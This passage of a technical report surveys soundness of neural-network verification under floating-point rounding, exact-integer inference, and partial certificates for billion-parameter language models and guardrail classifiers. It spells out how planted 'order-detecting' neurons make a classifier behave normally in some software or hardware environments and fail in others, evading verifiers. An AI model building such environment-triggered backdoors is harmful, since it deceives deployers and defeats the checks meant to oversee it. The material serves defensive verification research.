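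*No Soundness in the Real World* calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact result, and practically sound if they contain every result the deployed program can produce. Interval arithmetic is practically sound if it uses the program's precision and order of addition, and rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. If it adds in a different order, its bounds still contain the exact sum but may not contain the sum the program computes. DeepPoly, CROWN and zonotopes have the same weakness, because on a plain sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it.

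### Networks that detect their environment

An attacker can use these differences to make a classifier work normally at one precision and give wrong answers at another. Adding 1 stops having an effect at 2²⁴ in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and at 2⁵³ in 64-bit. A neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore outputs 0 at 32 bits and 1 at 64 bits. The attacker can connect this neuron to the rest of the classifier so that its output turns the wrong answers on or off.

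*No Soundness in the Real World* also describes three neurons that detect the order of addition.

- Order1 adds four copies of ω/4, then 1, then four copies of −ω/4, and repeats this 15 times. From left to right every 1 disappears and the sum is 0, but many other orders give a positive number.
- Order2 adds 512 copies of 1/256, then ω, then −ω. From left to right the sum is 2, but it is 0 if ω comes in the first half.
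- Order3 adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω. From left to right the sum is 512. If ω comes first, every 1 disappears and the sum is 0.

In the experiments, these neurons were planted in a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. When a neuron triggered the wrong answers, accuracy fell to 0.11%. The eight test environments combined two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. The table gives the accuracy of the Order1 network.

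| Environment | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

On three of the four combinations of library and processor, changing only the batch size switched the network between almost always right and almost always wrong. Order2 triggered only with Flux on a GPU with single images, and Order3 did not trigger in any environment.

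The next test ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 digit images. Each network has a possible execution in which it misclassifies nearly everything, so a practically sound verifier should certify none of the images.

| Verifiers | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | false assurance | caught | false assurance | false assurance |
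| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | false assurance | caught | caught | false assurance |

Order1 is easy to catch because intervals that follow the default order already include its harmful values. Order3 is hard to catch because every step of the default order is exact, so the output interval is the single number 512, which excludes the 0 that another order gives. The four verifiers that caught Order2 may have been lucky, because their intervals were wider or they added in a different order.

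The evidence is stronger for precision than for Order3, which fails only with an order that none of the eight environments used. All of these attacks also require an attacker who controls the weights and knows something about the deployment. They matter most to a deployer who gets weights from an untrusted supplier.

### Failed certificates on ordinary networks

Rounding can also break certificates for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studies certificates based on a Lipschitz constant L for the margin. In real arithmetic, an answer is robust to input changes of length up to ε if the margin exceeds Lε. L usually overstates how fast the margin changes, but the resulting slack may not absorb the rounding error.

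Murray tested this on a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and whose code has been formally proved correct. The search for a failure has three steps.

1. Start from a test image and use a standard attack to find a nearby point with a different answer.
2. Search along the line between the two for the place where rounding decides the answer.
3. Move away from that place to the farthest point whose certificate still reaches back to it.

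The search produced 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers at each precision (float16, float32 and float64). Murray checked every one in exact arithmetic. Some of the certified radii at float16 are large enough to matter for an image, but those at float32 are far too small, and those at float64 are smaller still. The certified points are artificial and were chosen to lie close to a decision boundary, so the search doesn't measure how often ordinary inputs are affected.

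A second experiment produced failures from real test images at the usual radii, but only after Murray altered the networks' biases. The altered digit classifier adds a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracts the effect again at the output. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel. In float32, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the addition rounds away any finer detail in the activations. The certifier does not detect this loss because the Lipschitz constant depends only on the weights.

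### A correction term for rounding

Murray repairs the certificate by requiring

margin − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at the original input, where the program measured the margin, and E₂ bounds it at any other input in the region. Both come from a standard bound on the error of a sum. Let u be the largest relative error of one rounding. Each of the n products in a neuron's sum goes through at most n roundings, counting its own multiplication, so its relative error is at most

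γ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

When nu is small, γ is close to nu, so it grows in proportion to the width. For larger nu, it grows exponentially. The table applies the formula to SmolLM2's width of 2,048. Its values, and the other figures for that width below, are this report's own calculations.

| Format | u | nu at width 2,048 | γ at width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 2⁻⁵³ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
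| float32 | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.00012 | 0.00012 |
| float16 | 2⁻¹¹ | 1 | 1.7 |
| bfloat16 | 2⁻⁸ | 8 | about 2,900 |

Murray restricts the method to networks in which every layer's input width n times the unit roundoff u is less than 1. The largest allowed width is therefore 2,047 in float16 and 255 in bfloat16. The bfloat16 limit excluded even the small digit classifier, which has 784 inputs. In float16, the method could rule out overflow on the test networks that met the limit, but it certified none of the standard test images.

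The formula assumes that the hardware rounds every partial sum to the stated format. Many accelerators instead add 16-bit products in float32, a case Murray leaves to future work. For a layer of width 2,048, the float32 row would then apply to the sum, and one 16-bit rounding would be added at the end.

Errors also pass from layer to layer. Leaving out biases and some tiny terms, the bound D on the accumulated error after a ReLU layer is

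new D = (s + g) × old D + g × r,

where s is the most the weight matrix can stretch a vector, r bounds the length of the layer's input, and g is approximately γ times the most the matrix could stretch a vector if all its weights were positive. For random weights at width 2,048, that last stretch is about 36, so at float32 g is about 0.0044.

The bound's growth with depth depends mainly on s. If training keeps s at 1, the bound reaches 11% of the input's length after 24 layers. Random matrices have s near 2, and the bound reaches about 900,000 times the input's length because it assumes that every layer stretches the error as much as it can. Neither figure is a certificate for SmolLM2, because Murray's certifier handles only dense ReLU networks and the theory does not yet account for rounding in smooth activation functions or residual connections.

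At float32, widening a five-layer network from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss in certified inputs from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. Using measurements from a higher-precision run of the same model recovered about four fifths of this loss. These measurements are easy to make before deployment, but they add computation for every input.

### Rounding every bound outward

A verifier can instead account for rounding at each step of its own analysis. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards, widens every product by one unit in its last digit and rounds each sum outward. Murray compared the two approaches by the share of test images that each network classifies correctly and the method certifies. The "measured" column uses the higher-precision run.

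| Images | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 measured | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 0.00% |
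| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.00% |

At float64, both methods keep all their certificates after allowing for rounding. At float32, GPUPoly keeps almost none outside MNIST, even though it covers a smaller region around each image than Murray does. GPUPoly widens every product in the analysis to allow for rounding, and later layers magnify each widening, whereas Murray subtracts one total for rounding error from the margin at the end.

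Part of GPUPoly's loss comes from running the analysis in float32. Murray also tried a 64-bit version that accounted for float32 rounding in the products but not fully in the sums. It recovered many certificates for the 62-class EMNIST network, reaching 52.13%, but only 3.00% on CIFAR-10. This version took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a graphics card, while Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop processor, plus a one-time calculation for each model.

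The networks suit Murray's method because their training kept the Lipschitz constants small. The loss from rounding also depends on more than network size. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but lost less than one percentage point, compared with 19 on CIFAR-10.

Many tools guarantee less than GPUPoly. PyRAT, from the verification competition, rounds its own bounds outward but proves properties of the network as computed in real arithmetic. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and NNV assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations.

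### Covering every summation order

GPUPoly's developers claim that their bounds hold for any order of addition, and Murray accepts this without checking. The Order3 neuron casts doubt on the claim. If the analysis adds from left to right at 64 bits and widens each product by one unit, the bounds on that neuron are about 510 to 516, which excludes the 0 that another order gives.

Finding the exact lowest and highest results over all orders is probably intractable. *No Soundness in the Real World* conjectures that it is NP-hard and proves that adding numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result. But a verifier needs only a safe bound, and the γ formula gives one. No term goes through more than n − 1 additions in any order, so the same allowance covers every order as long as each operation rounds to nearest in the stated format. For Order3 the allowance is more than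 1,000 in either direction, so the bounds include the 0.

An allowance that covers any order of addition is much larger than one for a known order. If the hardware adds 2,048 products in a balanced tree, pairing neighbours and then pairing the results, each product goes through one multiplication and only 11 additions. The allowance is then about 170 times smaller at float32. At float16, γ falls from 1.7 to about 0.006, which would make it feasible again to verify a layer of this width. A manufacturer that fixed and documented the order of addition would therefore make certificates considerably stronger.

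Verification must account for how the deployed software handles numbers very close to zero, as well as the order of operations. Murray tested TensorFlow and found that it replaces such numbers with zero in both float32 and float64, with no supported way to turn this off. The standard formulas for rounding error do not cover this, but slightly increasing their constants corrects them.

### Inference in exact integers

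Integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided the sum fits in the available bits. A program that uses only integers can therefore compute identical outputs on every machine. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes tritify, a program that runs existing models this way without retraining them.

Tritify first converts the weights to integers of about 19 bits. While the model runs, Tritify sets a scale for each tensor (the block of numbers that one operation takes in) from the tensor's largest value. It multiplies and adds the integers exactly in 64 bits, then rescales the result with an integer multiplication, a shift and a fixed rounding rule. It uses precomputed tables in place of the exponential in softmax, and an integer square root for normalization.

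Karim compared the outputs by their hashes, short fingerprints that differ if any bit differs. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 494 million parameters, gave the same hash on Apple and AMD processors, with one thread or many. GLM-4.5-Air, which has 107 billion parameters, matched at all 46 layers whether it ran on one machine or three networked ones. On graphics cards, Karim has shown agreement only for one matrix multiplication.

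Karim claims no speed advantage over floating point. Vector instructions and multiple threads cut the time for 512 tokens on Qwen2.5-0.5B from 133.7 seconds to 11.4, but both times are for tritify, so they don't compare it with floating point. The conversion doesn't save memory either. The packed model is 1.25 times as large as the 16-bit original, and the GLM-4.5-Air run stored its weights as four-byte integers, which took 427 gigabytes.

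The integer version also differs slightly from the original model. On 512 tokens of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two chose the same next token at 509 positions, and the other three were near-ties. The largest difference in any score was 0.21. Layer by layer, the integer version stayed close to the original through 16 layers of two larger models, though it sent tokens to different experts in 4 of 512 cases for OLMoE-1B-7B and 32 of 480 for GLM-4.5-Air.

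Matching hashes show that two machines computed the same function, but somebody still has to check that it is the right one. An early build of tritify used the wrong small constant in OLMoE's normalization and agreed with the original model on only 45.5% of expert choices, yet every machine running that build would have produced the same hash.

These results come from a preprint that lists Karim's affiliation as Pelloran, a company that sells services built on tritify. The preprint leaves the full logs and several hashes for a later release.

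### What integers change in a certificate

A certificate for a floating-point model has to specify the number format, the rounding rule and the order of addition, or include an allowance for anything it leaves unspecified. A certificate for an all-integer program only needs to specify the code and the input region. For this reason, *No Soundness in the Real World* mentions fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions with integers, as a possible route to practical soundness. Exact verifiers for small quantized networks already model the integers that the program computes.

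The difference is clearest for a single prompt with no perturbation. In integer arithmetic, an interval of width zero stays at width zero through all 24 layers, so running the model once determines the answer. If SmolLM2 runs in float32 and the verifier allows for every order of addition, the allowance in the first gate and up projections is about 0.0035, assuming random weights and inputs of typical size 1. By the earlier estimates, this grows to a radius of about 0.2 after one feed-forward layer. The next layer makes the bounds useless, so intervals could not prove that the order of addition leaves the next token unchanged.

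Exact integer arithmetic helps much less once the input can vary. The earlier box of radius 0.001 widens the bounds on those projections ten times as much as the rounding allowance does, and the bounds still grow too fast to certify anything. Integer arithmetic removes the uncertainty about which function the machine computes, but the interval rule still ignores the cancellation between weights.

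However, exact arithmetic does not require a very low bit width. Under linear relaxation, the slack that rounded activations add to each output falls from about 0.5 at eight bits to about 0.0002 at 19. A deployer who wants certificates more than compression could therefore use wider integers with almost no loss of precision in the bounds. The verifier would also have to model the lookup tables, since softmax bounds such as Vertex-Softmax assume exact exponentials.

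Because tritify takes each scale from the largest value in a whole tensor, other inputs in the same batch can also change a prompt's result. Karim also found that Qwen2.5-0.5B gave different outputs when it processed a text all at once and token by token, although the chosen tokens agreed. A certificate would have to fix the batch and the schedule or cover every possible batch and schedule. Fixed scales, or a separate scale for each token, avoid this dependence. According to Karim, another project, DetLLM, achieved such independence on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

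Weight-only quantization brings none of these benefits, because the multiplications still run in floating point. Quantizing both weights and activations to eight bits can bring some of them. A sum of 8,192 products of eight-bit integers is at most about 134 million, which fits in 32 bits, so the longest sums in SmolLM2 would be exact whatever the order of addition. If the software still computed normalization and softmax in floating point, the certificate would need a rounding allowance for those steps.

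## Guarantees already computed for billion-parameter language models

When a prompt's embeddings can vary, interval bounds become useless within the first three of SmolLM2-1.7B's 24 layers. Researchers have nevertheless computed guarantees for language models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They either kept the prompt fixed and let something else vary, such as some output weights or the model's random choice of words, or began the analysis at the last layer.

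### Sign flips in SmolLM2's output layer

Eamaz and Soltanalian looked for weights in SmolLM2's output layer that could all change at once without affecting the model's predictions. A hardware fault might flip a weight's sign, or a deployer might set some weights to zero to make the model smaller. The certificate covers 21,874 selected weights. Each can independently keep or flip its sign, which gives 2²¹⁸⁷⁴ combinations.

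The certified model differs slightly from the one Hugging Face released. Eamaz and Soltanalian gave the output layer its own matrix of eight-bit integers, separate from the token embeddings, so that editing it doesn't change the embeddings. They also converted the final vector to 16-bit integers before the last multiplication. The rest of the model stays in bfloat16, apart from the key-value cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. They tested the cache at 16 bits, at eight bits, and with eight-bit keys and four-bit values.

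#### Checking every combination at once

A token's score is a sum of products, each of one weight and one entry of the final vector. Flipping the sign of a weight whose product is p changes the score by −2p. The program therefore finds a token's lowest possible score by flipping the editable weights with positive products, and its highest by flipping those with negative products.

Suppose the chosen token scores 50 and has two editable weights, with products 3 and −1. Flipping the sign of the first weight lowers the score by 6, and flipping the second raises it by 2, so the score lies between 44 and 52. A rival token scores 40 and has one editable weight with a product of −1.5, so its score can rise to 43. In the worst case the chosen token still wins, 44 to 43, so this one comparison covers all eight combinations of flips. With 21,874 editable weights, the program adds up 21,874 possible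 changes instead of listing 2²¹⁸⁷⁴ combinations. Shrinking an editable weight or setting it to zero gives a product between the original and flipped values, so the same intervals cover those edits too.

These intervals are exact because each editable weight affects only one token's score. One combination of flips can therefore push the chosen token to its lowest score and a rival to its highest at the same time. If the check fails, some permitted combination closes the gap between their scores.

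The method's bounds do not grow with depth because the edits come after all 24 layers. For a given prompt, those layers compute a single final vector, so uncertainty enters only in the last multiplication, and no later layer magnifies it. When the model generates several tokens, it feeds each chosen token back into its first layer. As long as every check succeeds, that token is the same with or without the edits, and so is the next final vector. If the edits changed a weight in the first layer, their effects would pass through the rest of the model, and the bounds would grow as they did for changed embeddings.

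#### Which weights the certificate covers

The 21,874 weights make up about 0.02% of the output layer. Eamaz and Soltanalian used 512 passages of text to select weights whose possible effects are small compared with the margins. They then tried seven set sizes on another 1,024 passages, planning to keep the largest set with no failures. Even the smallest set had one failure with the 16-bit cache, so they kept that set, following a fallback rule they had specified in advance.

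The results depend heavily on which weights are chosen. The next table compares four ways of choosing the same number of weights. For each, it gives the number of passages, out of 8,192, on which some combination of flips changes a prediction.

| How the weights were chosen | Failures, eight-bit cache | Failures, eight-bit keys and four-bit values |
|---|---|---|
| By margins | 0 | 7 |
| By size of weight times largest activation | 61 | 69 |
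| By size of weight alone | 439 | 424 |
| At random | 4,971 | 4,990 |

With randomly chosen weights, about 61% of passages fail. The certificate therefore applies to weights with unusually little influence and does not show how the output layer as a whole would respond to faults.

Eamaz and Soltanalian also looked for the largest set of weights they could certify while allowing edits to change the model's 32-token continuation on at most 1% of passages. For both low-bit caches together, the largest certified set had 32,768 weights, compared with 1,024 when they ranked weights by size times activation. They use such sets to tighten bounds on a model's error rate on new text, since a model that behaves the same under many settings of its weights can be described in fewer bits. For SmolLM2 this gain is small, because the 32,768 free signs remove only 0.033% of the bits needed to record the signs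 of the output weights.

#### From single passages to a population

Each check covers one passage. To make a claim about more text, Eamaz and Soltanalian drew 8,192 passages at random from the test set of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model reads 1,024 tokens of each passage and then makes eight predictions. For four of them it receives the article's actual next tokens, and for the other four it continues from its own predictions. A passage fails if any permitted combination of edits changes any of the eight predictions.

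Four passages failed with the 16-bit cache, none with the eight-bit cache, and seven with eight-bit keys and four-bit values. These were 11 different passages.

The observed failure rate is 11/8,192, or 0.134%, but the true rate over the whole test set could be higher if the sample was lucky. The reported upper bound of 0.371% is the rate p at which the chance of seeing 11 or fewer failures falls to a chosen level α:

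sum over k from 0 to 11 of C(8192, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁸¹⁹²⁻ᵏ = α.

The experiment makes 168 statistical statements, and the chance that any of them is false should be at most 1/120. Each statement is therefore allowed an error probability of α = 1/(120 × 168) = 1/20,160, or about 0.00005. At p = 0.371%, the expected number of failures is about 30, and the chance of 11 or fewer is about 0.00005, so the reported bound is correct. A single bound at the usual 95% confidence would be 0.222%. With no failures, the bound is 1 − α^(1/8192) = 0.121%, which matches Eamaz and Soltanalian's figure for the eight-bit cache.

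The result combines a deterministic check of each passage with a statistical claim about the test set. The statistical claim holds with about 99.17% confidence, and only for passages drawn in the same way from the same articles, so it doesn't cover computer code or chat messages. The deterministic check holds only for the arithmetic used in the experiment, because another machine could compute slightly different final vectors.

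This certificate covers changes to the weights but not to the input. If a user rewords the prompt, the model computes a new final vector and may choose another token even with the same weights. The certificate also leaves out the effect of compressing the cache, because it compares each version with its own unedited predictions. Compression can change far more predictions than the certified edits do. In a separate test, SmolLM2 with eight-bit keys and four-bit values agreed with the 16-bit cache on 95.4% of tokens. With four-bit keys and eight-bit values, which take the same memory, agreement was only 81.6%.

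#### The same method on two other models

OLMoE-1B-7B has about seven billion parameters and uses about one billion of them for each token. Eamaz and Soltanalian certified 27,550 of its output weights on passages with 256 tokens of context. Of 8,192 passages, 15 failed in at least one cache setting, which gives an upper bound of 0.430% on the failure rate.

The check on GPT-2 small needed no statistical step because it covered every passage in a fixed set of 23,735. The signs of 50,623 weights can flip in any combination without changing any prediction on those passages. But this version of GPT-2 has only one bit per weight in its output layer and predicts the wrong next token on 82.8% of the passages.

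### Bounding the probability of a bad response

A language model usually samples each token from the probabilities it has computed, so one prompt can lead to many responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the prompt fixed and bounds the probability P that the response passes a check. The check can be any deterministic program that reads the complete response and accepts or rejects it.

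The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and P is the sum of these products over all responses that pass. There are far too many responses to list, so the BEAVER program explores them as a tree in which each branch adds a token.

1. It starts with an empty response and with bounds of 0 and 1 on P.
2. It takes the most probable unresolved branch.
3. If that response is unfinished, it runs the model once and adds a branch for every possible next token.
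4. If the response is complete, it runs the check. A pass adds the response's probability to the lower bound, and a failure subtracts it from the upper bound.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no unresolved branch is more probable than a chosen tolerance, or until it has used up its budget of model runs.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 or C with probability 0.1. The program expands A and finds that the response stops there 70% of the time, so the complete response "A" has probability 0.42. This response passes the check, which raises the lower bound to 0.42. The program then expands B and finds that the complete response "B" has probability 0.27. This response fails, which lowers the upper bound to 0.73. After three model runs, P lies between 0.42 and 0.73, and the gap of 0.31 is the total probability of the branches that might still pass or fail.

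The bounds are sound no matter when the program stops, because they allow for every unresolved branch going either way. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that taking the most probable branch first reaches any given tolerance in the fewest model runs. In practice, the program keeps at most 500 next tokens at each step and 10,000 branches overall, and adds the probability of everything it discards to the unresolved total.

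BEAVER works on models with tens of billions of parameters because every model run has an exact input. No interval passes through the layers, so extra layers add only the computation needed to run them. The difficulty is the number of possible responses.

#### Models, tasks and tightness

The evaluation covers five models and three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combines a request with instructions designed to provoke a harmful response.

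- In the privacy task, the model sees five names with their email addresses and then a sixth name. A response fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from a public collection of emails from Enron, the former energy company.
- In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program, and a response fails if it matches one of a set of rules for insecure code.
- In the toxicity task, the model continues a provocative text, and a response fails if a classifier called Detoxify gives it or any beginning of it a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

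Responses have at most 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the other two. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the upper bound on P is below 0.9, which means the response fails with probability above 10%. They call it safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9, and open otherwise.

| Model | Toxicity, average bounds on P | Toxicity, risky / safe / open | Code, risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
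| Qwen3-4B | 0.684 to 0.908 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.031 to 0.317 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.004 to 0.394 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.566 to 0.786 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.022 to 0.237 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The average lower and upper bounds on toxicity are 22 to 39 percentage points apart. They are tight enough to separate the two Qwen3 models from the other three, but they leave many individual prompts undecided. In the code task, 40% to 54% of prompts remain undecided.

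An earlier version of the paper reports much tighter bounds for mathematical word problems, in which the model must write a short algebraic expression. With at most 100 model runs per problem, the average probability of a correct answer was between 34.3% and 35.6% for Qwen3-4B and between 43.5% and 45.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. A few short expressions probably account for most of the probability in these math problems, whereas a provocative text has many plausible continuations.

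Verifying one prompt took about two minutes. Wadhwa and colleagues compare BEAVER with a method that samples responses at random and accounts for only the probability of the distinct responses drawn. In the toxicity task, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the model runs.

An ordinary confidence interval is a harder baseline to beat, because it needs only the share of sampled responses that fail, not their probabilities. Four of the five models averaged between 447 and 595 runs per toxicity prompt, enough to sample 14 to 18 responses of 32 tokens. A 95% confidence interval from so few responses can be about 50 points wide, so BEAVER's bounds are both narrower and deterministic. With the full budget of 2,500 runs, sampling would give 78 responses and an interval at most 22 points wide, about as narrow as BEAVER's best averages. BEAVER's advantage over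 sampling therefore depends on the budget and on whether the deployer can accept a small chance of error.

#### Longer responses and other settings

BEAVER becomes much less useful as responses get longer. Suppose the most probable next token always has a probability of 0.9. The most probable 32-token response then has a probability of 0.034, well above the tolerance of 0.001 used for code and toxicity. After 66 tokens, every branch falls below that tolerance. The program would stop before completing any longer response, so the answers of several hundred tokens that are common in chat would add nothing to the lower bound on P.

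The main results also apply only when the software samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. Many deployers instead lower the temperature, which makes probable tokens even more probable. In the earlier version of the paper, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.33 narrowed the bounds for Qwen3-4B on the mathematics problems from 1.3 percentage points to 0.1. In a test with Rust code, the number of risky prompts rose from 68 to 110 out of 204. Tighter bounds can reveal more risky prompts, but a lower temperature also changes how often the model writes insecure code, so the two counts measure different behaviour.

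Bounds computed for a 16-bit model don't apply to its four-bit version, but the deployer can run BEAVER unchanged on the four-bit version. Quantization is therefore much less of a problem for BEAVER than for linear relaxation.

BEAVER needs those token probabilities, which many companies don't reveal for the models they sell. Its bounds also depend on the accuracy of the check. If Detoxify misses an insult, BEAVER counts the response as passing.

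#### Many prompts and written reasoning

Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results to a distribution of prompts, much as Eamaz and Soltanalian extend theirs to a population of passages. They draw 300 prompts at random, get a deterministic verdict on each, and compute a confidence interval for the share of risky prompts. In the privacy task, for every model, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution are risky, with 95% confidence. In the toxicity task, the lower limit is 14% for Qwen3-4B, 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 83% to 90% for the other three models. Open prompts count as not risky, so the true shares may be higher.

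They also tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering. They sampled reasoning texts, kept each one fixed, and bounded the probability that the answer following it passes the check. When the reasoning contained a draft of secure code, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed these failures.

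### Verifying the last layer of a guardrail

Many deployers use a separate classifier, called a guardrail, to block harmful prompts before they reach the language model. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three such classifiers to recognise toxic text and analysed the last layer of each. The classifiers are based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters.

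The classifier turns the prompt into a final vector x and computes z = w·x + b. It then converts z into a score between 0 and 1, and blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. The score always rises with z, so a verifier only has to find the lowest z in the region.

To define that region, Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each classifier and drew a box around their final vectors. They rotated the box to match the directions in which the vectors vary most. If the box extends from l_i to u_i along direction i, the lowest z is

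the sum over i of min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i), plus b,

with the weights rotated in the same way. This is the interval rule for a single linear layer, where it is exact. A successful proof would show that the classifier blocks every prompt whose final vector lies in the box.

Kezins and colleagues tried one large box and several smaller ones around clusters of vectors, with two thresholds. Every proof failed because they always found a point in a box that the classifier would let through. They conclude that all three classifiers have safety holes.

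The evidence supports a weaker conclusion about actual prompts. The lowest z lies at a corner of the box, where every coordinate takes its most harmless-looking value. If the 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B's final vectors varied independently over equal ranges and the weights were random, the corner would be about 88 standard deviations below the average z. Real vectors vary more in some directions than in others, which reduces that distance, but there may still be no prompt that produces a vector near the corner. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't turn such a point back into text, so the embedding gap also exists at the output end of the model. A box also fails if it contains even one toxic prompt that the classifier misses.

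The boxes can also be too small. When Kezins and colleagues drew a single box for the Llama classifier from 9,900 toxic prompts, it contained 23% of the 100 held-out toxic prompts. Even a successful proof for a box like this would not cover most new toxic prompts.

A second analysis replaces the box with a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the same vectors. Because z is linear in x, z is normally distributed under each Gaussian, and a standard formula gives the probability that it exceeds the threshold. At the threshold that best balances missed toxic prompts against blocked harmless ones, the reported coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% at a lower threshold, set to catch every toxic prompt in the evaluation set.

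These percentages describe the fitted distributions and have no confidence level for real prompts, because the fit may be poor. An attacker can also look for toxic prompts whose final vectors are rare under the fitted distribution.

### Guarantees from sampling alone

Purely statistical guarantees require only the model's responses, so they also work when a company hides the token probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues list earlier certificates of this kind for bias, knowledge, multi-turn conversations and AI agents' choice of tools. The basic procedure is to count failures on randomly drawn prompts and bound the failure rate with the formula that gave 0.371% for SmolLM2.

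If this procedure samples one response per prompt, it bounds the average failure rate, which can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose one model fails 5% of the time on every prompt, and another fails half the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. Both average 5%. By the definition used for BEAVER, the first has no risky prompts, while 10% of the second model's prompts are risky. Telling them apart requires sampling many responses to each prompt or bounding each prompt's failure probability.

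These procedures also leave out changes to a prompt unless the distribution contains them, and even then they don't cover the worst change. Randomised smoothing covers every change up to a certain size. One version shows the model only a random selection of the prompt's tokens in each run. For example, the model might see 12 tokens of a 128-token prompt at a time. If an attacker replaces three tokens, about 74% of the selections contain none of them, and the answers to those selections stay the same. In the worst case, the other 26% all switch from the most frequent answer to its closest rival. The original answer therefore remains the most frequent if its share of the selections before the attack exceeds the rival's by more than about 52 percentage points.

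The guarantee weakens quickly as the model is given more of the prompt. If each selection contains half the tokens, one replaced token appears in half the selections, and the lead would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The model must therefore answer from less than half the prompt for the guarantee to cover even one replaced token. That may be enough to recognise an angry review, but it is rarely enough to follow an instruction or predict the next word.

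Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Some smoothed text classifiers use 9,000 to 30,000 samples. At 100 trillion operations per second, SmolLM2 would need between 40 seconds and a little over two minutes to run that many, if it processes all 128 positions each time with the hidden tokens masked. A single ordinary run would take less than a hundredth of a second. Smoothing each token of a 100-token response separately would take more than an hour. Removing the hidden tokens instead of masking them would cut the computation to about a tenth.

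The next table lists what varies in each guarantee. None of the deterministic results covers a region of changed prompts for a whole billion-parameter language model.

| Guarantee | Model size | What varies | Property | Deterministic or statistical | Quantized parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eamaz and Soltanalian, SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 21,874 output weights | Eight token predictions stay the same | Deterministic for each passage, statistical over Wikipedia text | Eight-bit output layer, cache down to eight-bit keys and four-bit values |
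| Eamaz and Soltanalian, OLMoE | About 7 billion | 27,550 output weights | Eight token predictions stay the same | Deterministic for each passage, statistical over Wikipedia text | Eight-bit output layer, cache down to eight-bit keys and four-bit values |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, one prompt | 4 to 70 billion | The model's random choice of response | Probability that a response passes a check | Deterministic | None reported |
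| Wadhwa and colleagues, many prompts | 4 to 70 billion | The prompt, drawn at random, and the response | Share of risky prompts | Deterministic for each prompt, statistical over prompts | None reported |
| Kezins and colleagues, boxes | Up to 8 billion | The guardrail's final vector | The guardrail blocks everything in the box | Deterministic, but every proof failed | None reported |
| Kezins and colleagues, Gaussians | Up to 8 billion | The guardrail's final vector | Probability of blocking under a fitted distribution | Probabilistic, with no confidence level for real prompts | None reported |
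| Randomised smoothing | Up to about 1 billion in the work that Casadio and colleagues list | A limited number of changes to the input | The smoothed model's answer stays the same | Statistical | Applicable to any format |

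## Deployment decisions when only part of a model is verified

A company that deploys a billion-parameter model will usually have mixed evidence, perhaps a proof about a small classifier and test results for everything else. Partial readiness, a term coined for this report, means that some components, properties or inputs of a system have a sound certificate and others do not.

### What a partial certificate covers

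A useful description of partial readiness specifies four things.

- **Component.** The sign-flip certificate for SmolLM2-1.7B covers only a tiny part of the output layer.
- **Property.** A proof that an attention head keeps favouring the same token does not show that the model's answer stays the same.
- **Share of inputs.** A verifier usually succeeds on some inputs and fails on others.
- **Build.** This means the exact file, number formats, software and hardware. The same Nemotron 3 Ultra file computes different functions on Hopper and Blackwell cards.

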